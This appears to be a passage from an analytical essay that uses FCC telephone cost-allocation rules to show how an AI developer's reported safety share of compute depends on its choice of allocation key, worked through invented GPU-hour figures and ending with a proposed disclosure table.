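In 1987 the FCC's Joint Cost Order set rules for telephone companies that ran regulated and unregulated businesses together. Without such rules, a company could charge the costs of a new computer business to telephone customers, who had nowhere else to go. Section 64.901 of the federal communications rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), sets out an order of preference:

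1. Assign a cost directly to the regulated or unregulated business whenever possible. A van that repairs only regulated lines is an easy example.
2. Group the remaining common costs into categories of similar items, and divide each category by analyzing where the costs come from. A company might divide the rent on an office by the floor space each business occupies.
3. If that isn't possible, link the category to another one that the company has already assigned or divided. Cleaning costs could follow the rent.
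4. If there is no such link, use a *general allocator*, which divides the category in the same ratio as all the expenses already assigned or attributed.

If the first three steps charge $90 million to the regulated business and $10 million to the unregulated one, the general allocator charges a tenth of the chief executive's salary to the unregulated business.

The Code of Federal Regulations has a separate rule for investment in switching equipment and outside plant, such as cables and poles. The company divides this investment by relative use in the year when unregulated use peaks. If the unregulated business uses 10% of a cable one year and 20% the next, its share of the cost is 20%. This protects telephone customers from paying for capacity that the company built for its other business. Like peak-load pricing, the rule bases the charge for capacity on the busiest period.

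Large carriers also had to file a manual describing how they separated the two kinds of cost. FindLaw (2025) lists the requirement as current in January 2025. PocketLaw's *Allocation of Costs* lists sections on independent audits and annual certification in the same set of rules. An auditor can use such a manual to check whether a company did what it said it would do, which is easier than deciding whether the result is fair.

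### The hierarchy applied to the invented quarter

Direct assignment attributes the 4 million GPU-hours of safety-only experiments to safety and the 60 million GPU-hours of pre-training and capability experiments to capability. The mixed run, pre-release evaluation and idle time make up the other 36 million.

For the 20 million hours of the mixed run, the second step asks where the hours came from. If 10% of the prompts concerned harmlessness, an accountant could stop there and charge safety 2 million hours. Another accountant might object that the prompts differ in length and look for an indirect link instead. If a quarter of the compute for training the run's reward models went to the safety one, safety's charge would be 5 million. An accountant who finds both measures unconvincing has to use the general allocator:

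4 ÷ (4 + 60) = 6.25%, and 6.25% of 20 million is 1.25 million.

So the same rule can give 1.25, 2 or 5 million hours, depending on how strong a causal link the accountant requires. The first two figures are below safety's incremental cost of 3 million hours, and the general allocator would charge safety less than half of that cost.

The general allocator misallocates the mixed run because it depends on unrelated work. If the company doubled its safety-only experiments to 8 million hours, safety's part of the run would rise from 1.25 million to about 2.35 million hours, and if it halved pre-training instead, safety's part would rise to about 1.8 million, though neither change would affect the run itself. Safety-only experiments would have to reach about 10.6 million hours before the allocator assigned safety the 3 million hours that harmlessness added.

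Applying the general allocator to all 36 million remaining hours gives safety another 2.25 million and a total share of 6.25%. The calculation started with that same ratio, so the allocator has added no information about them. This does little harm when the leftover cost is an executive's salary, but in the invented quarter the allocator would divide more than a third of the total.

The peak-use rule might be more helpful. Halving pre-training in the next quarter raised the safety-only experiments' share of the hours used from 4.5% to 5.9%. A regulator worried about inflated safety shares could divide shared costs according to usage in the quarter when capability work took its largest share. Safety's share would then stay at 4.5%, but it would also stay there if the safety team had actually done more work in the second quarter. The FCC's rule also favored one side, since it was meant to protect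 one group of customers.

### Pricing a network that nobody built

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 made established local telephone companies lease parts of their networks to competitors. The FCC had to set a method for pricing those parts, and basing prices on the companies' recorded costs would have made competitors pay for old or badly planned equipment.

The FCC chose *forward-looking* cost, which is what it would cost to provide the equipment today. As the U.S. Supreme Court summarized the rules in *Verizon v. FCC* (2002), the price of a network element, such as a local line, is its total element long-run incremental cost (TELRIC) plus "a reasonable allocation" of common costs. TELRIC is the added cost of providing the whole quantity of that element, over a period long enough for the company to change its capacity. It assumes the most efficient technology available and the cheapest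 network layout, keeping only the existing locations of the switching centers.

The established companies objected that these were the costs of a hypothetical network, and that prices based on them would not encourage anyone to compete by building a real one. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the FCC's method was not unreasonable, which is a much weaker finding than that it was correct. Verizon, which had lost, described the ruling as finding the method a permissible interpretation of the Act.

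For AI compute, a forward-looking cost would be based on the hours a run would need now, rather than the hours logged. Suppose better training methods could now reproduce the mixed run in 12 million hours, or a run for helpfulness alone in 10.5 million. The forward-looking incremental cost of harmlessness would be 1.5 million hours, half the 3 million it added to the actual run. A legislator who wants to know how much compute a safety requirement would take next year should use the 1.5 million, while someone checking whether a company kept a promise needs the hours it actually used.

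Using forward-looking costs would not remove the need for an allocation key either. After calculating the incremental cost of each element, the FCC still had common costs to divide, and requiring a "reasonable" allocation does not determine each element's share.

### The rules in 2026

The separations rules are still in force, but in 2001 the FCC froze the factors that carriers use to divide their costs. The FCC's *Jurisdictional Separations and Referral to the Federal-State Joint Board* (2019) extended the freeze to the end of 2024, and a 2024 FCC rule with the same title extended it again for up to six years, until December 31, 2030. The latest extension applies to rate-of-return carriers, whose regulated prices depend on their costs. These carriers still use ratios that are about 25 years old.

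The FCC has asked a joint board of federal and state regulators whether to make the freeze permanent and whether anyone still needs the rules. Carrier groups want to keep the rules and make the freeze permanent, according to Communications Daily's *Carrier Groups FCC Shouldn't Delete Separations Rules but Make Freeze Permanent* (2025). A company that has built its accounts around an allocation key may value the key's stability more than its accuracy.

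The rules for separating regulated from unregulated costs have lost most of their practical effect. In 2008 the FCC stopped applying its cost-assignment rules to AT&T, Verizon and Qwest, whose prices it capped. In *Wireline Competition Bureau Finds No Significant Adverse Comments on Direct Final Rule* (2026), the FCC confirmed that its repeal of the requirement for financial reports connected with the cost allocation manuals would take effect on June 15, 2026. No carrier had filed these reports for nearly two decades. California's utilities commission objected that the reports helped it check how carriers divided their costs. The FCC replied that states could use their own powers to get the data.

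Forward-looking pricing is still lawful under the 2002 decision, but the 1996 Act's obligations may shrink. PolicyRisk's *FCC Trims Old Rules for Smoother Internet Calls* describes an FCC proposal to end, by December 31, 2028, established companies' special duties to connect with competitors. The FCC has also proposed ending the remaining access charges that carriers pay one another for handling calls. Each carrier would then recover its costs mainly from its own customers, and regulators would have one less reason to divide those costs.

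### What telephone regulators had that AI lacks

Published formulas made allocation consistent because companies could not each choose their preferred allocation key. They also let critics dispute specific figures. California, for example, argued that nearly half of local switching equipment did not depend on traffic, while the Ozark Plan put the share at 25%. The Joint Board could answer with an analysis of about 200 switching offices.

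Critics sometimes got cost-sharing rules changed. Until 1969, the Modified Phoenix plan averaged the cost of cheap long-distance circuits that served only interstate calls with that of more expensive shared circuits. Bell and the state commissions' association argued that this overstated interstate costs by about $500 million. The FCC dropped the plan, noting that 12 states received 70% of the extra costs the plan moved to interstate service, although they would account for only 40% of interstate costs based on actual use.

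This openness had limits. California complained that staff first saw the full Ozark Plan in a letter from AT&T, 26 working days before their report was due. The rules made the allocation consistent and open to challenge, but they did not make it correct. A study of switching offices could measure how much equipment depended on traffic, but it could not determine whether interstate callers should pay 5% or 15% of the cost of a local line.

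The FCC could choose an allocation key and require companies to use it. No regulator has that role for AI compute, so a developer can pick its own key and change it between reports. A legislature could fix this by giving an agency the power to set the key.

Telephone companies could also measure minutes, and each minute belonged to a local or long-distance call. People largely accepted the count of minutes but disputed how to weight it. GPU-hours work just as well for jobs with a single purpose, but a regulator has no equivalent count to weight when one run mixes safety and capability work.

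Telephone services also had prices, which the Ozark formula used directly. These prices gave people a reason to pay attention to the allocation key, since interstate callers could expect higher bills when regulators moved $130 million in costs to interstate service. Safety work has no price, and no customer's bill changes if a developer moves 5 million GPU-hours from capability to safety in a public report. Because nobody loses money from a poor key, it could last for years.

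## How much the reported safety share depends on the key

An AI developer must make several choices besides the allocation key to calculate a safety share. The table applies those choices to the invented quarter one at a time. Each row keeps the choices made in the rows above it, except that the six treatments of the mixed run are alternatives to one another.

| Choice | Safety hours (million) | Total hours (million) | Safety share |
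|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-only experiments, spare capacity at no charge | 2 | 100 | 2.0% |
| Spare capacity at the full rate | 4 | 100 | 4.0% |
| Add pre-release evaluation | 8 | 100 | 8.0% |
| Add the mixed run, split by prompts | 10 | 100 | 10.0% |
| Add the mixed run at incremental cost | 11 | 100 | 11.0% |
| Add the mixed run at its Shapley value | 13.5 | 100 | 13.5% |
| Add the mixed run at stand-alone cost | 16 | 100 | 16.0% |
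| Add the mixed run, split equally | 18 | 100 | 18.0% |
| Add the whole mixed run | 28 | 100 | 28.0% |
| The same, with idle time spread over used hours | 28 | 88 | 31.8% |

The last share is almost 16 times the first, although every share comes from the same log. The mixed run makes the most difference, up to 20 percentage points. Evaluation adds 4 points, idle time at most 3.8 and spare capacity 2.

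Much of the mixed run's effect comes from splits that few people would defend. Between incremental and stand-alone cost, the safety share varies only from 11% to 16%. The treatment of evaluation accounts for 4 points, almost as much, so a company that debates formulas should also take care not to count coding benchmarks as safety work. Choosing between the Shapley value and division in proportion to stand-alone cost changes the share by only 0.9 points.

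How much a choice changes the safety share also depends on the choices made before it. Spreading idle time multiplies the share by 100/88, which adds half a percentage point to a share of 4% and 3.8 points to a share of 28%.

The table treats all pre-training as capability work. If safety research needs the full model, the Shapley value assigns half the cost of pre-training to safety. That would add another 20 percentage points to the safety share, as much as counting the whole mixed run as safety work.

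### Research compute or all compute

The invented log leaves out the chips that serve customers. If those chips ran for another 100 million hours, compute would be split evenly between the logged work and serving customers, a split like the one Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI in 2025. A safety share of 4% in the log would then be 2% of all compute, and a share of 28% would be 14%.

Research took a larger part of OpenAI's compute in 2024 than in 2025. A company whose products are gaining users may therefore report a falling safety share even if its research priorities stay the same. If research drops from 65% to 50% of all compute while safety stays at 4% of research compute, safety's share of all compute falls from 2.6% to 2%.

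Including more compute in the total can raise the safety share, because some of the added compute may also count as safety work. Suppose misuse classifiers use 5 million of the customer hours. With the safety-only experiments, that makes 9 million safety hours out of 200 million, or 4.5%, compared with 4% for research alone.

Companies also differ in which customer hours they count as their own. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic pays for the compute that cloud companies use to run its models for their customers, which was roughly 10% of Anthropic's total compute in 2025. OpenAI did not pay for the equivalent compute at Microsoft, which may have been as large as 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. If each company reported that safety took 4% of the compute it paid for, counting the cloud companies' chips for both would leave Anthropic's safety share at 4% and lower OpenAI's to as low as 3.2%. Excluding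 them for both would raise Anthropic's share to 4.4% and leave OpenAI's at 4%.

For a fast-growing company, the date when the fleet is measured affects the safety share more than any of the factors above, as it did for OpenAI's 20% pledge. A safety program that used 50,000 H100-equivalents throughout 2025 would have used 13% of OpenAI's fleet at the start of the year, when Epoch AI estimates the fleet had 386,000 H100-equivalents, and 2.9% at the end. If the fleet grew at a constant percentage rate, the program's share of the whole year's compute would be about 5.6%.

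Outsiders may not know the total. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google DeepMind's compute is about 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, so 50,000 chips could be 2% to 5% of it. Google could narrow that range by publishing a number, but it would first have to decide which of DeepMind's work belongs to Google's core business, such as search and advertising.

### Shares of a dollar total

Dollars look like a more reliable base because auditors check them. Anthropic's S-1 reported $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If a safety budget had tripled over that year, its share would still have fallen by more than a fifth.

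*Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, notes that the total includes spending beyond serving customers, but neither Sacra nor EconoTimes reports an amount for safety. Safety's part would be about $390 million, or 4.4% of the total, if two guesses are right: that research took all of the 73% that Gan calculated did not go to serving paying customers, and that safety's share of research at Anthropic, 6% for one week in July, was the same for the whole half-year.

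The total compute bill is enough to calculate revenue per dollar of compute, which Forlini reports Anthropic is focused on improving. Calculating safety's share in dollars also requires a price for the hours safety teams used. Expensive short-term compute made up $5.0 billion of Anthropic's $9.863 billion bill in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose short-term compute cost 1.5 times as much per hour as the rest, and safety teams used 5% of all hours. Safety's share of the bill would be 4.2% if all its hours were under long-term contracts and 6.2% if all were short-term. When jobs can move freely between the two kinds of capacity, the choice of which price to charge them is another allocation key.

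The form of the contract can also change the dollar total. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) explain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic used to buy mainly cloud services, which it recorded as an expense when the capacity became available. It increasingly leases equipment directly, which accountants treat more like an investment. Totals from 2025 and 2027 may therefore not be comparable, even for the same number of chips.

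Comparisons between companies also depend on the key. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, but its year-end power capacity was about 75% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added capacity late in the year, paid less for its chips or used less efficient ones, or that the figures may follow different accounting methods. If the two companies had spent the same amount on safety compute, Anthropic's safety share of spending would have been 2.4 times OpenAI's. If they had used the same number of megawatts for safety, Anthropic's safety share of power would have been only about a third higher than OpenAI's.

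Another possible denominator is a company's total spending. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites reports that OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, about twice its cloud spending. Safety compute worth $340 million would be 2.1% of the cloud bill but 1% of all costs. Epoch AI's breakdown of AI companies' spending uses total operating expenses, including non-cash items such as stock-based pay. That is reasonable for comparing compute with staff, but it is a poor base for a safety share because non-cash charges can change the share. In the third quarter, Anthropic recorded a non-cash charge of about $2 billion for matching its employees' charitable donations with shares, which would have lowered a safety share of 4.5% of operating expenses to 4.0%.

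### When two developers change places

To see whether rough percentages can still show which of two companies does more safety work, suppose a second invented developer also has 100 million hours of research compute. It uses 7 million for safety-only experiments, 2 million for pre-release evaluation and 8 million for a mixed run. The table assumes that each key assigns safety the same proportion of this mixed run as of the first developer's.

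| Treatment of the mixed run | First developer, without evaluation | Second developer, without evaluation | First developer, with evaluation | Second developer, with evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 4% | **7%** | 8% | **9%** |
| Split by prompts | 6% | **7.8%** | **10%** | 9.8% |
| Incremental cost | 7% | **8.2%** | **11%** | 10.2% |
| Shapley value | **9.5%** | 9.2% | **13.5%** | 11.2% |
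| Stand-alone cost | **12%** | 10.2% | **16%** | 12.2% |
| Split equally | **14%** | 11% | **18%** | 13% |
| Counted whole | **24%** | 15% | **28%** | 17% |

The second developer leads 7 to 4 on safety-only work but trails 17 to 28 when evaluation and the whole mixed run also count. Without evaluation, the first developer overtakes it once more than a quarter of the mixed run counts as safety. That threshold lies between the shares given by incremental cost and the Shapley value, so the ranking depends on the choice between two methods that economists take seriously. With evaluation, the threshold falls to a twelfth.

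If each developer picks its own key, their reported shares can't be meaningfully compared. The first could report 28% while the second reports 7%, or the second could report 17% while the first reports 4%. Either one can appear to do about four times as much safety work as the other without misreporting any hours.

Publishing limits helps, but readers have to compare them carefully. With evaluation included, the safety share ranges from 11% at incremental cost to 16% at stand-alone cost for the first developer, and from 10.2% to 12.2% for the second. Although these ranges overlap, the first developer has the higher share at both limits and everywhere between them, provided the same key applies to both. Without evaluation, the second developer has the higher share at the lower limit and the first at the upper limit, so the order depends on the key.

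These rankings also assume that both companies' spare capacity counts in full. If 6 million of the second developer's 7 million safety-only hours ran on preemptible chips and counted as free, it would trail the first developer even on safety-only work, with 1 million hours to the first's 2 million.

### What a fixed key can still show

One company's figures over time are easier to interpret, as long as the key stays the same. Suppose the first developer moves 2 million reserved hours from capability experiments to safety-only experiments in the next quarter. Its safety share of the 100 million hours rises by 2 percentage points whether it leaves the mixed run out, splits it or counts it whole. Readers who dislike the company's key can still see how much safety work grew. Growth rates need more care because they depend on the key. A rise from 4% to 6% is a 50% increase, while a rise from 28%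 to 30% is an increase of about 7%.

Relabeling can create a false trend in the reported safety share. If the company counts mixed runs entirely as safety work, it can raise its share from 28% to 38% by adding a few safety prompts to 10 million hours of capability experiments. Splitting hours by prompts is harder to abuse this way. If the added safety prompts make up 1% of all prompts in those experiments, the share rises by only 0.1 percentage points.

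A change in research methods can similarly make the reported share misleading, even if no one intends it. Suppose the safety team finds that 3 million hours of its separate experiments work just as well inside the mixed run, which grows to 23 million hours. The safety research is the same as before, but the share for safety-only work falls from 4% to 1%. The share that also counts evaluation and a fixed 10% of the mixed run falls from 10% to 7.3%. If the whole mixed run is counted instead of 10%, the share stays at 28%. A reader who saw only one of the falling shares would conclude that the company had lost interest in safety.

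A company with a "fixed" key can fix either the rule, for instance by always charging incremental cost and measuring it again each quarter, or the number that the rule once produced, as the FCC did when it froze the telephone carriers' ratios. If better methods reduced the incremental cost of harmlessness from 15% of the mixed run to 10%, a company that kept using 15% would report 3 million hours instead of the true 2 million.

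Whenever a definition changes, the company should publish one quarter's figures under both the old and the new version. Readers can then separate the effect of the definition from any change in the work. This doesn't show whether work has moved into mixed runs. Readers can spot that only if the company reports the size of those runs.

### A disclosure that readers can recalculate

The company can avoid most of these problems by publishing the parts of the calculation. For the invented quarter, assuming an equal amount of compute for customers, a useful disclosure would look like this:

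| Line | Million GPU-hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-only experiments on reserved chips | 2.0 | Job log |
| Safety-only experiments on preemptible chips | 2.0 | Job log |
| Safety evaluations | 2.4 | Job log, by type of test |
| Ordinary benchmarks | 1.6 | Job log, by type of test |
| Capability-only work | 60.0 | Job log |
| Mixed run, safety and capability | 20.0 | Job log |
| Idle and failed time | 12.0 | Scheduler records |
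| **Total research compute** | **100.0** | |
| Serving customers, reported separately | 100.0 | Job log |
| Lower limit for safety in the mixed run | 3.0 | Estimate from ablations |
| Upper limit for safety in the mixed run | 8.0 | Estimate, given an existing pre-trained model |

If the company also reports that 10% of the mixed run's prompts concerned safety, readers can reproduce every row of the first table and try a different key or total without requesting more information.

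A short summary could state that safety-only experiments took 4% of research compute and that another 20% went to a run that served both purposes, with safety accounting for 3 to 8 of those 20 points. If the company publishes a single percentage, it should put the key and the total in the same sentence, because news reports tend to drop footnotes. For example, "Safety-only experiments took 4% of research compute" is harder to misquote than "safety share: 4%".

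The two limits are the least reliable lines because the company estimates them itself. A company that has run no ablations should leave them blank instead of guessing, and readers would then have to allow for anything from 0 to 20 million hours. What counts as "safety-only" is also open to dispute, so the company should state how much capability benefit it tolerates in that line.

Compute disclosures could adopt some practices from financial reporting. Cape Fear Advisors points out that footnotes in audited accounts set out each accounting policy, and that from a company's first annual report its auditor normally has to name the matters that were hardest to test. An auditor of compute disclosures could also name such matters, probably the ablation estimates and the line between safety and capability experiments.

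Comparisons between companies would also require common definitions. Strauss and O'Reilly note that American regulators already make oil and gas producers report output, average prices and production costs on a common basis. They want AI developers to do the same for tokens, and to disclose how much of their contracted computing capacity is in use. Common definitions of safety-only and mixed work would be harder to write than those for oil, because classifying the work requires a judgment about its purpose.

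Companies may object that such a table would reveal too much about their research to competitors. Some of this information can be published, since Epoch AI reports that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research compute when they went public. A company that wants to hide the size of its cluster could set the first quarter's total to 100 and express every later figure on that scale. Readers could still see whether each line grew or shrank, but not how many chips the company has.
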